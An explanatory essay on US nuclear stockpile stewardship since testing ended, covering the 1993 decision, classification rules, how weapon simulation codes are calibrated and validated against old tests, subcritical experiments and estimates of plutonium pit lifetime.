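# Nuclear Stockpile Stewardship: Trusting Weapons Simulation Codes That Are Certified in Secret

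## The end of nuclear testing and what had to replace it

Stockpile stewardship is the programme through which the United States maintains and assesses its nuclear weapons without exploding them. It took shape in the mid-1990s, after Congress had halted explosive testing. The tests had begun in 1945 and numbered 1,054, according to the defence magazine War on the Rocks. Three national laboratories, Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, now assess the arsenal by running computer simulations, conducting experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion, inspecting ageing weapons and reviewing one another's work. They do nearly all of this in secret and advise the President each year on the state of the weapons. People without access to the secret work have to decide how far to trust that advice.

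Political support for the arrangement has wavered. *How the United States achieved its de facto nuclear test ban* (Cortright, 2025) describes President Trump's announcement in the autumn of 2025 that the United States would test again, and the response of his energy secretary, Chris Wright, that it planned no nuclear explosions "at this time". The policy of not testing has survived so far. A September 2026 Wall Street Journal article by Heather Somerville, reprinted in nuclear-news' *America Leans on Fusion Breakthroughs to Turbocharge Its Nuclear Weapon Arsenal* (2026), described a fusion plant under construction in Albuquerque. Its developers intend to subject weapon parts to the stresses of a nuclear blast without a return to explosive tests.

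### The warhead and the three laboratories

A modern American warhead explodes in two stages. In the first stage, called the primary, chemical explosive surrounds a hollow plutonium core, the pit. The explosive drives the pit inward until the plutonium is dense enough to sustain a fission chain reaction, in which splitting atoms release neutrons that split more atoms. Just before the implosion, a small amount of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, flows into the pit. The heat of fission makes this gas fuse, releasing extra neutrons that speed up the fission. Reis, Hanrahan and Levedahl (2016) explain in *The Big Science of Stockpile Stewardship* that the primary then gives off a great quantity of x-rays, which a surrounding case traps, and that the trapped energy sets off the second stage, or secondary. *How Do Nuclear Weapons Work?*, a lay account by the Union of Concerned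 Scientists, explains that fission energy drives the fusion of hydrogen in the secondary.

The two stages make up the nuclear explosive package. Engineers can test most of the warhead's other parts, such as the fuzes, electronics and casing, on a bench as often as they like, so the end of nuclear testing mattered far less for those parts. The package, especially the primary, is harder to assess without nuclear tests, and a primary with too low a yield may fail to ignite the secondary.

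Los Alamos, in New Mexico, was founded during the Manhattan Project. Los Alamos and Livermore, in California, designed the nuclear explosive package of every American warhead, and they competed fiercely for new designs during the Cold War. Sandia, which has sites near both, designs the electronic controls and handles the weapons engineering. The government owns all three laboratories, and contractors run them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Nuclear Weapons Complex* (2020), the Department of Defense builds and operates the missiles and aircraft and sets the requirements for the warheads, while the Department of Energy oversees the warheads through its semi-autonomous National Nuclear Security Administration.

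### What a nuclear test measured

An underground test showed whether one device, under one set of conditions, exploded with about the force its designers expected, but it revealed little about why. *Stockpile Stewardship and Nuclear Testing* (Miller, 2025) attributes this to nuclear weapons being "optically thick", meaning that information from the inside has a hard time reaching instruments on the outside. Designers could not directly measure even the yield, the energy the explosion released. They inferred it, along with some other gross features, and relied on computer simulation and non-nuclear experiments for the details. They adjusted the simulations to fit individual tests, and they often needed different adjustments for different tests within the same design family.

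The United States also never ran enough tests to establish reliability by counting successes. If a weapon works with probability *p* in each test, the chance of *n* successes in a row is *p*ⁿ. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a weapon works at least 95 per cent of the time takes 59 straight successes, because 59 is the smallest *n* for which 0.95ⁿ is below 0.05. The country produced more than 70 types of warhead in the Cold War, so it averaged about 15 tests per type, even on the false assumption that every test served a weapon that entered the stockpile. At the same confidence level, 15 straight successes would support a claim of only about 82 per cent reliability.

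The devices in the tests also differed from the weapons in the field. George Miller, who designed warheads at Livermore in the 1970s and became its director in 2006, writes that almost no stockpiled weapon ever went through a test resembling its intended use. The laboratories made compromises, some of them extensive, and then relied on calculation and judgement to connect the test device with the real one. For example, the planners of Icecap, a joint British and American test that crews prepared in Nevada in 1993, wanted to know whether the cold of space would affect a missile warhead. They intended to chill one with dry ice and lower it down a hole 1,600 feet deep, but they never fired it.

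Miller concludes that "nuclear weapons were never certified by nuclear tests." Certification is a laboratory's formal statement that a weapon type will work as required. It was, and remains, a statement of confidence by experts who have weighed test data, simulations, design margins and one another's criticism. On this view, the country gave up one source of evidence when it stopped testing in 1992 but kept the same method of certification.

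Miller has a stake in that conclusion, since he helped to create the stewardship programme. In March 1992, before the programme existed, he told a congressional panel that further limits on testing would be imprudent. The arithmetic still supports his conclusion. The National Academies' *QMU and the RRW Program* adds a historical case, the Hiroshima bomb, which the military used without any prior test, although that bomb was much simpler than a two-stage warhead. But Miller's own experience also shows the value of testing. In 1974 he joined a group at Livermore that was designing the secondary for a bomb called the B77. The design relied on new concepts beyond the available design tools, and it did not perform as the group anticipated. Miller took over, and about four months later a completely new design worked at nearly full yield. Tests could not prove a weapon reliable, but they could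 show confident designers that they were wrong, with evidence nobody in the laboratory could dispute. Whatever replaced testing would need some way to do the same.

Miller considers overconfidence the main risk for the laboratories today, but he doubts that a few demonstration shots would cure it. He argues that the shots would probably succeed and so make the designers more confident. In his view, only a large programme of difficult designs, with failure allowed, could teach humility, and he thinks such a programme is neither necessary nor worth the cost.

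### How testing stopped

The decision to stop testing was political, and the weapons laboratories opposed it, arguing throughout that they could not vouch for ageing weapons without tests. Mikhail Gorbachev suspended Soviet tests in 1985 and invited the United States to follow. In 1986 the House of Representatives voted 234 to 155 to cut off money for explosions above one kiloton, but the Senate refused. Ray Kidder, a Livermore designer, publicly disagreed with the laboratories, telling Congress that experienced designers could keep the stockpile reliable by remaking weapons as they aged.

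After the Soviet Union collapsed, the case for new nuclear weapons weakened and Congress moved to end testing. An amendment by Senators Hatfield, Exon and Mitchell suspended tests for nine months and required a complete halt by 30 September 1996 if other countries had stopped by then. It passed the Senate 68 to 26. President George H. W. Bush opposed it, but its sponsors had attached it to a spending bill that included money for his home state of Texas, and he signed the bill on 2 October 1992.

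The law allowed the laboratories to carry out up to 15 tests before the final halt to fix specific problems of safety or reliability, three of them with the United Kingdom. In the spring of 1993 officials asked the new energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, to approve all 15. O'Leary, a lawyer and former utility executive with no background in nuclear weapons, surprised her staff by saying she needed to learn more first. She called a meeting in Washington for 17 and 18 May.

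Two accounts of that meeting differ on who attended and which side they took. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson, who had done fieldwork at Livermore and later interviewed ten of the people present, gives one in the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works*. In his account, the laboratory directors arrived with a full-size mock-up of a weapon sliced in half and found that O'Leary had invited three physicists who favoured a test ban to argue with them in front of her: Kidder, Sidney Drell of Stanford and Frank von Hippel of Princeton. Von Hippel (2019), in *The Decision to End U.S. Nuclear Testing*, recalls a fourth outsider, the former defence secretary James Schlesinger, who wanted Britain to be able to test and thought the United States might as well join in. In this version, Drell also supported the tests, because he expected the laboratory directors to back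 a test ban treaty only if they got the tests.

That left Kidder and von Hippel to attack the technical case, and the wording of the law helped them. A safety test had to concern a specific new safety feature on an existing warhead. The only such feature on the list was a less sensitive chemical explosive for submarine missile warheads, which the Navy had already rejected. A reliability test required the President to certify to Congress that it was vital to national security, and von Hippel saw no sign that the laboratories had a specific worry about any weapon. Von Hippel was a declared opponent of testing, but his account has some support from Miller, who presented Livermore's proposals that day. Miller later recalled a confidence test for each type of weapon, tests to improve margins and make manufacture easier, and tests to fill gaps in basic physics. These were reasonable things for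 a weapons scientist to want, but hardly any of them involved repairing a known fault.

The meeting went badly for the directors. Late on the second day, by Gusterson's account, one of them, whom von Hippel remembers as Al Narath of Sandia, said the laboratories could accept O'Leary's position if they received as much money for not testing as they had for testing. O'Leary took her conclusion to the National Security Council, where, as von Hippel heard it, the secretaries of defense and state and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff all opposed her. President Clinton sided with her. On 3 July 1993 he told the country that the arsenal was safe and reliable, and that more tests might bring some improvements but would do too much harm to the effort to stop other countries from testing.

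### The programme that followed

Victor Reis, a Pentagon research official who had attended the meeting, became the Energy Department's assistant secretary for nuclear weapons that August and was responsible for carrying out the bargain. *The architect of stockpile stewardship* (Spivey, 2020) gives his account of how the work began. He asked each laboratory director for one senior weapon designer and one senior scientist, took the six of them, including Miller, off site, and told them that they would probably neither build new weapons nor test again.

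The group set itself three tasks: understand nuclear explosions well enough to find and correct faults that appeared as the weapons aged, advise the President on whether to resume testing, and keep the ability to resume it. It recommended one large new facility and one dedicated high-performance computer for each laboratory. Reis and colleagues put the expected cost at $4 billion to $5 billion a year for ten years, about the same as the testing programme had needed.

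Military officials objected that they always tested aircraft before flying them. Reis suggested that General John Shalikashvili, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, put the question to the laboratory directors in person. He did, and said someone should ask it again every year, which is how the annual assessment began.

The new programme also had an easier question to answer than the old one. Designers in the testing era mostly wanted to know whether an untried idea would work, while their successors mostly ask whether age or refurbishment has changed a design that worked before. Miller compares the refurbished weapons to a restored 1980s Chevrolet. That comparison will not hold for ever, because the laboratories are beginning to consider designs that differ in some details from anything they tested. *From Stewardship to Transformation* (2025), published by Livermore's policy centre, CGSR,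 criticises the government for reshaping the weapons complex for stewardship and never renewing it to produce new capabilities at scale.

Under Kidder's plan, the country would have replaced ageing weapons with identical copies of tested designs, an approach closer to the Russian one. Stewardship instead allows weapons to change a little with each refurbishment and relies on scientists to judge that the changes are harmless. Kidder went on to criticise the programme he had helped make possible, and the physicist Richard Garwin, a long-standing government consultant, joined him. The dispute matters because stewardship requires outsiders to trust the scientists' judgement rather than a factory's ability to make exact copies.

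### What secrecy removes

Those scientists work under unusually strict secrecy rules. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 set up a separate legal category, Restricted Data, for information about the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons and the production of their materials. Most government secrets become secret when an official classifies them, but Restricted Data is secret from the moment it exists until the government removes it from the category. In 1954 Congress moved information on the military use of the weapons into a second category, Formerly Restricted Data, which is still classified despite its name. According to the Department of Energy, this meant the armed forces no longer had to go through the slow process of obtaining "Q" access, the clearance for weapon secrets, for everyone who handled a weapon.

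To see classified information, a person needs both a clearance and a "need to know," meaning that the work at hand requires that particular information. Restricted Data is divided into further compartments. The Department of Defense's *The Nuclear Weapons Handbook 2020* (2020) describes a special marking for anything that reveals how a thermonuclear weapon or its components work, along with several numbered "Sigma" categories. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018) provides for public complaints about classification policy and for proposals to declassify, but it is hard for outsiders to argue for releasing a document when they cannot know its contents.

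These rules remove checks that most sciences rely on. Weapon scientists cannot publish their main results in open journals, where any competent reader might find a mistake. Strangers cannot repeat the work, because only a few institutions in the world have the codes, the materials and the permission. The data from more than a thousand American explosions are largely closed, so a university physicist who wrote a rival code would have little to compare it with. Much of the laboratories' fusion research is publishable, though, and Reis and colleagues argue that contact with academic scientists helps to maintain public confidence in the people who look after the stockpile. This contact lets outsiders judge those people's ability as physicists, but not the warheads themselves.

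The 1993 meeting shows how much depends on who is admitted. Von Hippel had no clearance until the Energy Department gave him one for the meeting, in a single day by Gusterson's account. The department, whose own laboratories were under question, could have kept him out by doing nothing. Knowing the limits of his expertise, von Hippel suggested that O'Leary invite Kidder, who knew weapon design from the inside.

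Secrecy has the same effect on public argument now. In September 2025 the defence analyst Mark Schneider called for new tests and described certification as "a quasi-political exercise". Miller replied with a detailed defence, but wrote that a complete evaluation needs classified information and that most of the programme's successes remain classified. He may well be right, but a reader without a clearance has no way to settle the dispute. Miller recommends a new external review with access to all the data, and says that the last such study dates from 1999.

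During the testing era, outsiders saw no more of the calculations than they do now, but seismologists in other countries could record underground explosions. A test could also prove a designer wrong overnight. Confidence now rests, in Miller's words, on "the credibility of the individuals and the integrity of the processes", and the public can observe very little of either. What can make a secret judgement credible once the experts who reach it no longer face an explosion that might prove them wrong?

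## The simulation codes and how they are checked against old tests

Weapon scientists check their codes by simulating devices that the United States exploded decades ago and comparing the results with what the instruments recorded. These comparisons can still show that a simulation is wrong. If a code reproduces the recorded data, they have some grounds for using it on a weapon that has aged or been altered. How strong those grounds are depends on how the code came to match the old data and how closely the weapon resembles the tested devices.

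### Building a code

A code starts from equations that describe how metal and gas move under pressure, how neutrons and x-rays travel, and how energy passes between them. In Gibson's *One byte at a time* (2025), an article from Los Alamos, the code director Jimmy Fung uses a cup of coffee as an example. To predict how the cup will change, a physicist first writes a model, which is a set of equations for the heat, forces and materials involved, and then writes a program that solves them.

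Solving the equations requires data about materials. An equation of state gives a material's pressure at each density and temperature. Opacity measures how strongly hot matter blocks x-rays, and a neutron cross section gives the likelihood that a neutron will react with a nucleus. Because a computer cannot solve the equations at every point and instant, programmers divide the object into small cells and time into short steps. This approximation, called discretisation, loses any detail smaller than a cell.

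The laboratories join many such models into integrated codes that simulate a whole explosion. A National Academies study of the three laboratories' science reported that a typical Livermore code had 750,000 to a million lines, plus about three million in shared libraries. The study's committee praised much of the physics but found that Livermore and Los Alamos had no systematic documentation of what their codes contained and relied on the developers' memory. Livermore acknowledged that this was a serious defect, yet the team behind each code had shrunk from about 25 full-time staff to about 17 since the mid-2000s. Even a reviewer with every clearance would have had to ask the developers how a code worked.

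### Verification and validation

Verification means checking that a code solves its equations correctly. A programmer can run it on a problem with a known exact answer, or shrink the grid cells and see whether the result converges. Validation means checking that the equations describe reality, which requires measurements. The National Academies' *Overview*, the opening chapter of a 2009 evaluation that Congress requested, adds that the simulation must include every essential feature of the weapon's behaviour. A code can solve its equations correctly and still leave something out. In a follow-up letter that July, the National Academies (2009) concluded that comparison with data is the only way to learn how much poorly modelled or missing physics matters.

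Laboratory staff showed the committee that studied the codes how a simulated implosion changed when they varied the parameters of a physics model, the model itself, and the numerical method. All three affected the result, but the parameters had the smallest effect. An analyst who estimated the error by varying only the parameters, as earlier methods tended to do, would have missed the two larger sources.

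The committee also heard that a switch to a more modern equation of state had made one code's results less accurate. Staff re-examined the new data and expected to improve the code, which the committee took as a good sign. The published account does not give the cause. One common cause is an error in the old data that had been cancelling an error elsewhere, so that correcting the first exposed the second.

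### Knobs and calibration

Calibration means adjusting a code's inputs until its output matches known test results. Some adjustments have a physical basis. For example, physicists know the properties of plutonium only within limits, so a designer may pick the values within those limits that best fit the tests, then leave them fixed. Other adjustments, which weapon scientists call knobs, are numbers that a designer changes only to make the output match the tests. The National Academies' *Glossary* remarks that "there is no firm physics in a knob." It advises designers who use knobs to keep the same settings across all the calculations for a weapon, and warns that heavy use of them weakens a simulation's ability to model similar data.

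Fung's cup of coffee can illustrate the danger, with invented numbers. Suppose the coffee starts at 80 °C in a room at 20 °C, and that heat loss through the walls of the mug and evaporation from the top each remove 2 per cent of the coffee's excess over room temperature per minute. The temperature after *t* minutes is then 20 + 60e^(−0.04*t*), which gives 47 °C after twenty minutes.

Suppose a modeller has never thought of evaporation. The simulation includes only heat loss through the walls, so it gives 20 + 60e^(−0.02*t*), or 60 °C after twenty minutes. Measurements show that this is 13 degrees too hot. The modeller doubles the heat loss through the walls, and the simulation now matches every measurement on that mug, at every time and from every starting temperature. Then somebody puts on a lid that stops evaporation. The real coffee is at 60 °C after twenty minutes, but the simulation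 still gives 47 °C. All the earlier measurements came from open mugs, so they could not have revealed the mistake.

In a paper on the risks of stewardship, David Sharp and Merri Wood-Schultz, retired Los Alamos weapon scientists, argue that a calibrated code is at best partly validated, because it needed calibrating only after some of its predictions had failed. Experiments are needed to show whether the adjustment still works under new conditions. For a warhead, that may take a nuclear explosion, and Sharp, like other critics of the test ban, concludes that only nuclear testing can control the risk.

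### Rebuilding the old tests

Baselining is the laboratories' most systematic use of the test archive. For each type of weapon, designers build a model that reproduces its past test results as accurately as they need. They can then put an aged part or a new material into the model and see how much the result changes.

The archive behind these models covers more than 800 underground tests between 1958 and 1992, along with earlier ones in the open. Instruments recorded the gamma rays, neutrons and x-rays from each device, and chemists analysed the radioactive debris. Much of the record is film, written notes and traces from oscilloscopes, which draw an electrical signal as a curve on a screen. When the committee visited in 2008, the laboratories were scanning this material and reanalysing it with modern codes.

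Scientists now often simulate the weapon, the detector, the cables and the oscilloscope, calculate the trace that should have appeared on the screen, and compare it directly with the one recorded on film. Earlier scientists might instead have converted the old trace into an estimate of what the weapon did. Younger scientists also have to learn what the original instruments could and could not measure, a skill the committee was glad to see passed on.

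This work turned up errors in the reported data, in the old analyses and in the codes. Some table entries were wrong or in the wrong place, and correcting such errors sometimes resolved long-standing disagreements between simulation and experiment. Livermore and Los Alamos also differed over how to convert debris measurements into a number of fissions, which affects the yield they infer. A designer who had calibrated a code to one of the faulty figures would have built the error into the code.

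The committee judged the laboratories' use of the archive careful and thorough, but the archive is uneven. Some designers' notebooks were missing, and some data were kept in scientists' safes. Records were least complete for the early tests, which were more likely to include failures and anomalies. Designers also rarely tested weapons close to the point of failure. The archive therefore has far more data on weapons that worked with margin to spare than on the conditions in which a weapon would fail, which are what an assessor most needs to know about an ageing warhead.

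### The energy balance problem

The best-known disagreement between the codes and the tests lasted for decades. In the 1960s Livermore built its first two-dimensional codes for the combined flow of matter and radiation. When designers applied them to nuclear tests, the tests appeared to violate the conservation of energy. The fault had to lie in the codes, the data or the interpretation of the measurements. The problem became urgent after testing ended in 1992, because designers could no longer check each new weapon directly.

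Miller writes that the laboratories have solved the energy balance problem through advances in theory, better simulation and experiments that confirmed the answer. He counts this among the most notable achievements of stewardship. A Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory press kit says its scientists developed the first quantitative three-dimensional model of energy balance inside an exploding weapon.

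Physics Today's *LLNL Physicist Omar Hurricane wins prestigious E.O. Lawrence Award* (2009), a prize announcement, is probably the fullest public account of the work. Hurricane, a Livermore specialist in secondaries, led a team that resolved an "anomaly" involving two very different areas of physics. The announcement doesn't mention energy balance, but Miller, who nominated Hurricane, recalled working on the same anomaly as a designer nearly thirty years earlier. Hurricane described first identifying the physical process, then building computer models that make predictions about it, and finally running experiments to check them. A Livermore manager said the result was a physics-based model that could simulate warheads across a wide range of conditions.

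That is the right way to remove an adjustable parameter, and the prize suggests that people with access to the work thought highly of it. But the public does not know which physics was missing, how large the discrepancy was, or which tests the new model reproduces. Nearly all the testimony comes from Livermore and the agency that funds it.

Other official documents are also more cautious. NNSA's *Science, Technology, and Engineering for Stockpile Stewardship*, which a web archive captured in 2009, lists energy balance among the challenges still ahead. The National Academies study of the laboratories' science, written after Hurricane's prize, reported that the people who develop the codes admitted they could not yet robustly predict "energy flows and boost" without calibrating to experiments on each problem. (Boost is the burst of extra neutrons from the fusion gas in the pit.) The accounts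 may be compatible, since scientists can explain an anomaly before every working code predicts the effect reliably, and Miller was writing more than a decade later. Without the classified papers, an outsider can only say that the laboratories found an explanation they believe and that, some years later, their codes still needed calibration in the same area.

### Ten million times more computing

The government pays for both the codes and the supercomputers bought to run them through a programme that began in the mid-1990s as the Accelerated Strategic Computing Initiative and became the Advanced Simulation and Computing programme in 2005. According to a 2006 NNSA plan, its first decade went largely into simulating weapons in three dimensions, and its second was meant to make the simulations more predictive. The NNSA (2002) announced an early milestone in which a Livermore simulation calculated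 the yields of both stages of a weapon for comparison with past tests. Kim Molvig, an MIT professor who chaired the panel that reviewed it, said it far exceeded the requirement.

Three-dimensional simulations matter because two-dimensional ones assume that the weapon is symmetrical about an axis, and a crack or an uneven joint breaks that symmetry. Xabier Garaizar, a scientist at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, writes in *The Need for a Strong Science and Technology Program* (2010) that as late as 2009 a three-dimensional simulation with full physics took days or weeks on the fastest machines, while a proper estimate of uncertainty needed hundreds or thousands of runs. By December 2024, the laboratory's *Science-Based Stockpile Stewardship* described regular use of detailed three-dimensional simulations. Livermore's newest machine, El Capitan, is an exascale computer, which means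 it can perform about 10¹⁸ calculations a second.

Miller estimates that computing power has grown by a factor of ten million over thirty years. The gain in detail is much smaller, because halving the width of the cells in three dimensions produces eight times as many cells and usually requires halving the time steps too, so the work grows sixteenfold. If the laboratories had used the entire increase for finer cells, each cell would now be about 56 times narrower, since 56⁴ is roughly ten million.

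They also used the extra computing power to model physics that designers had long known to be important but could not fit into older machines. Adding this physics improves a code in a way that finer cells cannot, but only if the designers know what was missing. A faster computer would not have helped the coffee modeller, who had never thought of evaporation.

### Matching whole classes of design

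The number of tests that one version of a code can reproduce is a better sign of progress than the speed of the machines. According to Miller, designers often recalibrated from test to test before 1992, but they now validate a simulation against all the tests in a broad category at once, often without significant changes to the calibration. One such category is every device with insensitive high explosive, which is much harder to set off by accident. In *Nuclear Fundamentals Orientation Module 2*, a training course for Los Alamos staff, Jimmy Fung (2023) describes the same shift, from "calibration-heavy simulations" in 1992 towards simulations grounded in science.

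Matching old tests is evidence for a code when the same settings have to work for many of them. If designers could change an adjustable number for every test, the code would match them all however bad its physics was, but if one value has to work for twenty tests, the code can fail on nineteen after the value is fitted to the first. The comparison is still weaker evidence than a prediction, because designers already know how the old tests came out and can keep working on a code until it agrees. Miller does not say how many tests each category contains or how many adjustable numbers remain, and an outsider would need both figures to judge how hard the comparison was to pass.

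Miller also admits that although the laboratories can match large parts of the historical database with some adjustment, describing all of it with a single approach to simulation "remains beyond the state of the art". Charlie Nakhleh, who heads weapons physics at Los Alamos, told Gibson that a simulation matching the database would deserve a very high degree of confidence. Confidence in a simulation therefore has to vary by weapon, and is strongest for weapons like those the code already reproduces.

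### Distance from a tested design

The calibrated coffee simulation becomes less accurate as the cup differs more from the one used for calibration. If the potter changes the clay so that the walls lose 10 per cent less heat, the simulation is wrong by only about one degree after twenty minutes. If the walls lose half as much heat, it is wrong by seven degrees, and with the lid on it is wrong by thirteen. The flaw was already in the simulation when it was calibrated, but small changes to the cup barely reveal it.

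Warheads depart from the tested designs in two ways. Old warheads change gradually through ageing and refurbishment, while a new design differs from the tested ones from the start. In 2007 the NNSA argued that the small changes in old warheads would accumulate, and gave this as a reason to build a Reliable Replacement Warhead, a new design with wider safety margins that would be easier to vouch for.

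Congress asked the National Academies whether the laboratories could certify such a warhead without a nuclear test. The National Academies concluded in their *Summary* that this was possible in principle if the design was sufficiently "close" to tested ones and the laboratories improved their methods of weighing margins against uncertainties. The design had to rest on well-understood physics and resemble successful tested devices in key respects, and non-nuclear experiments had to bridge any gaps. The committee much preferred a design that lay between two tested ones to one that lay beyond them all. Changes should also lead away from "cliffs", the points at which a small loss of performance turns into failure.

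The laboratories had no agreed way to measure how close a new design was to those already tested, and the committee had none to offer. It mentioned statistical candidates such as the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an object lies from the average of a group, in units of the group's spread. To use it, somebody has to list the properties that count. A modeller who listed a mug's size, shape and wall thickness but forgot the lid would find no distance between a covered mug and an open one. The committee expected expert judgement to remain a large part of any answer. It recommended that the laboratories explain in detail why particular old tests were relevant to a new design, and check any definition of closeness against past anomalies and their repairs.

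New features can also introduce new ways to fail. For example, adding plutonium to a primary may increase its yield margin, but may also make a nuclear explosion more likely if the chemical explosive accidentally detonates at a single point.

The Reliable Replacement Warhead showed how demanding the condition could be. Its nuclear components had all been tested, and its primary reportedly derived from a well-tested device that never entered the stockpile. The Federation of American Scientists' *Reliable Replacement Warhead Is a Symptom, Not the Solution* recounts that JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government, still judged that the laboratories could not yet certify it. Congress refused to fund the programme for 2008.

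The same condition applies to two warheads whose nuclear explosive packages Livermore is now designing. The W80-4 will arm a new Air Force cruise missile, the first new missile since 1992 to get a warhead designed for it. The W87-1 will replace an older warhead and arm the new Sentinel intercontinental missile. In December 2024 Livermore reported that in 2023 the W80-4 had entered production engineering and the W87-1 had entered development engineering. It described both warheads as based on tested nuclear designs that need no new nuclear tests.

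The W87-1 is the harder case, because it is the first warhead since testing ended in which every component is newly made. Earlier refurbishments reused many old parts. Even a faithful copy of a tested design can differ from the original if a new factory makes the metal differently. Miller, writing in November 2025, says that the designs now under consideration keep the size, weight and yield of their predecessors and stay within a well-tested "design space", although their physical form could count as new. That would meet the committee's preference for designs that lie between tested ones, if the laboratories are right about the boundaries of that space. Livermore is running full-system tests and hundreds of smaller ones, none of them nuclear explosions, to check the models that certification of the two warheads will depend on.

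## Experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion

Weapon scientists can still compress plutonium, detonate explosives around a mock pit and take old warheads apart, as long as they never start a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction. Some of this work supplies data for the codes, and some checks their output. Designers can commit to a prediction for a new experiment before anyone knows the result, which they can't do for an archived test.

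### From small samples to whole implosions

The smallest experiments measure how materials behave. Researchers squeeze a sample slowly, or fire a projectile at it from a gas gun and record the shock that passes through it. The measurements go into the equation of state and into models of strength, a metal's resistance to changing shape. The Nevada test site has a large gas gun called JASPER for this work, and staff train on a scaled-down version that fired its 400th shot in March 2026 (Nevada National Security Sites, 2026).

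Hydrodynamic experiments test a whole implosion. Scientists surround a mock pit, made of material that cannot sustain a chain reaction, with high explosive and set it off. The experiments are called hydrodynamic because metal flows like a liquid under enough shock, as the Government Accountability Office's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2026) explains. At Los Alamos, accelerators take X-ray images of the implosion from two directions, and designers compare the shape and density in the images with those in the simulation.

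R&D World's *Plutonium Research to Advance Stockpile Safely* (2017), an article supplied by Livermore, describes one such series, Sierra Nevada. Livermore, Los Alamos and Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment planned five shots with mock parts and a sixth with plutonium. Before the fourth, Livermore's researchers simulated how the mock parts would respond to the blast. Afterwards they reported that the X-ray images "remarkably mirror the simulations". The shot tested a real prediction, but Livermore was judging its own code and gave no figure for the remaining difference. The series also concerned warhead safety rather than performance.

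Mock pits don't show how plutonium itself behaves. Its behaviour is complicated, partly because two of its crystal forms differ in volume by nearly 20 per cent. To study it under explosive shock, the laboratories have conducted more than 30 subcritical experiments in a tunnel complex nearly 1,000 feet below the Nevada desert. Chris Frankle, a Los Alamos physicist interviewed in *Answers from underground* (Gibson, 2025), calls them "our only source of ground truth on explosively driven plutonium". Each device implodes inside a steel vessel while a pair of X-ray machines called Cygnus records its motion, density and symmetry. Workers then permanently seal the vessel in a tunnel.

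The plutonium stays subcritical because each fission leads, on average, to fewer than one further fission. If that average is *k*, one fission starts a chain that averages 1 + *k* + *k*² + …, or 1/(1 − *k*), fissions. The chain averages two fissions when *k* is 0.5, ten when it is 0.9 and a hundred when it is 0.99. A new machine called ZEUS will use this effect to measure how close the imploding plutonium comes to a self-sustaining reaction. It will send a burst of neutrons through the metal, and detectors will record the gamma rays from the fissions.

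Scientists also have questions about the last part of the implosion. Scorpius, a 400-foot accelerator under construction, will take four successive X-ray images of that stage. ZEUS and Scorpius make up the Enhanced Capabilities for Subcritical Experiments (ECSE).

Outsiders learn very little from the experiments. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Conducts 34th Subcritical Nuclear Experiment* reports that the NNSA announced that the May 2024 experiment "performed as predicted". Readers cannot tell from this what the designers had predicted or how much error they would have accepted.

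None of these experiments reproduces what happens once the plutonium sustains a chain reaction: the rapid growth of fission, the boost from the fusion gas, and the ignition of the secondary. Laser experiments at Livermore's National Ignition Facility create fusion and some of the extreme conditions, but in a tiny capsule of fuel. Only the nuclear tests that ended in 1992 showed the whole sequence in a weapon. Code developers had told the National Academies that they still needed calibration for boost. Scientists can measure how an old pit implodes, but they have to calculate how any change in the implosion affects the yield.

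### Taking weapons apart

A simulation of an ageing warhead also needs an accurate description of the warhead's present condition. This comes from stockpile surveillance, in which staff withdraw weapons from service, dismantle them and examine the parts. The Pantex plant in Texas evaluates, repairs and dismantles the weapons, and the Savannah River Site in South Carolina tests the reservoirs that hold the tritium. In a 2006 statement, the NNSA listed factors that can affect reliability, including ageing explosives and other organic materials, corrosion of uranium or plutonium, and defects found through surveillance.

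Inspection works best on common faults. If a fault affects one weapon in ten, a random sample of ten has a 65 per cent chance of including at least one faulty weapon. If it affects one in a hundred, the chance falls below 10 per cent. Inspectors must also recognise the fault, and dismantling a thirty-year-old warhead cannot show them what a sixty-year-old one will look like. Scientists therefore age plutonium artificially by adding plutonium-238, which decays much faster than the plutonium in pits. Inspectors can use these aged samples to learn which faults are likely to appear first.

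### The hundred-year estimate

Plutonium damages itself as it ages. Its nuclei decay and emit particles that knock atoms out of place, while helium from the decay collects in small bubbles. Some atoms drift back into position, repairing part of the damage. When testing ended, nobody knew how much damage would remain after several decades. The energy department originally estimated that a pit would last 45 years, according to Tri-Valley CAREs, a campaign group, and officials had used that estimate to argue for a new pit factory. The old one, at Rocky Flats in Colorado, had closed in 1989.

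In 2006 Los Alamos and Livermore completed a large study of how long pits last. They had reanalysed old nuclear tests of pits of different ages, measured naturally and artificially aged samples, and simulated primaries with the properties changed by ageing. JASON reviewed the study, and *Pit Lifetime* (Hemley, Meiron and colleagues, 2007) is JASON's unclassified account. Sidney Drell, one of the physicists at O'Leary's 1993 meeting, was a co-author.

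The change in composition was the easiest part to calculate. About half a per cent of a pit is plutonium-241, which has a half-life of 14.4 years and decays into americium, a poorer fuel for fission. If radioactive decay were the only limit, pits could last several hundred to more than a thousand years. The researchers had worried more about void swelling, in which radiation damage opens cavities in a metal and makes it expand, as happens in some reactor materials. They found no sign of it. It was also unlikely in theory, because an atom forced into the crystal adds less volume to this form of plutonium than a missing atom removes.

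The laboratories used such findings to estimate a pit's lifetime in years by comparing a margin with an uncertainty. The margin *M* is how far a primary's expected performance exceeds the minimum needed to ignite the secondary, and the uncertainty *U* is the possible error in the assessment. Ageing reduces *M* by an amount *S* each year, and *U* grows because scientists know *S* only to within *δS*. The pit's lifetime ends when *M* equals *U*.

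A primary's estimated lifetime depends heavily on its starting margin, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose a primary begins with a margin of 3 and an uncertainty of 1, and loses 0.01 of margin a year, give or take 0.01. Adding the uncertainties gives a lifetime of (3 − 1)/(0.01 + 0.01), or 100 years. Treating them as independent errors and adding their squares gives 133 years. If the primary begins with a margin of only 1.2, the two methods give 10 years and 18 years. Raising that margin to 1.4 doubles the 10-year figure to 20, although the plutonium ages as before. Hemley and colleagues likewise found that the method of handling errors matters most when the margin is small, and they considered plutonium ageing secondary to the management of margins.

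They concluded that most types of primary had "credible minimum lifetimes in excess of 100 years" with respect to plutonium ageing. For the others, the laboratories had proposed or begun remedies. The laboratories' own minimum for most pits was 85 years, according to an NNSA statement quoted by Arms Control Wonk (2006). The full studies are classified, so outsiders cannot see why the two figures differ.

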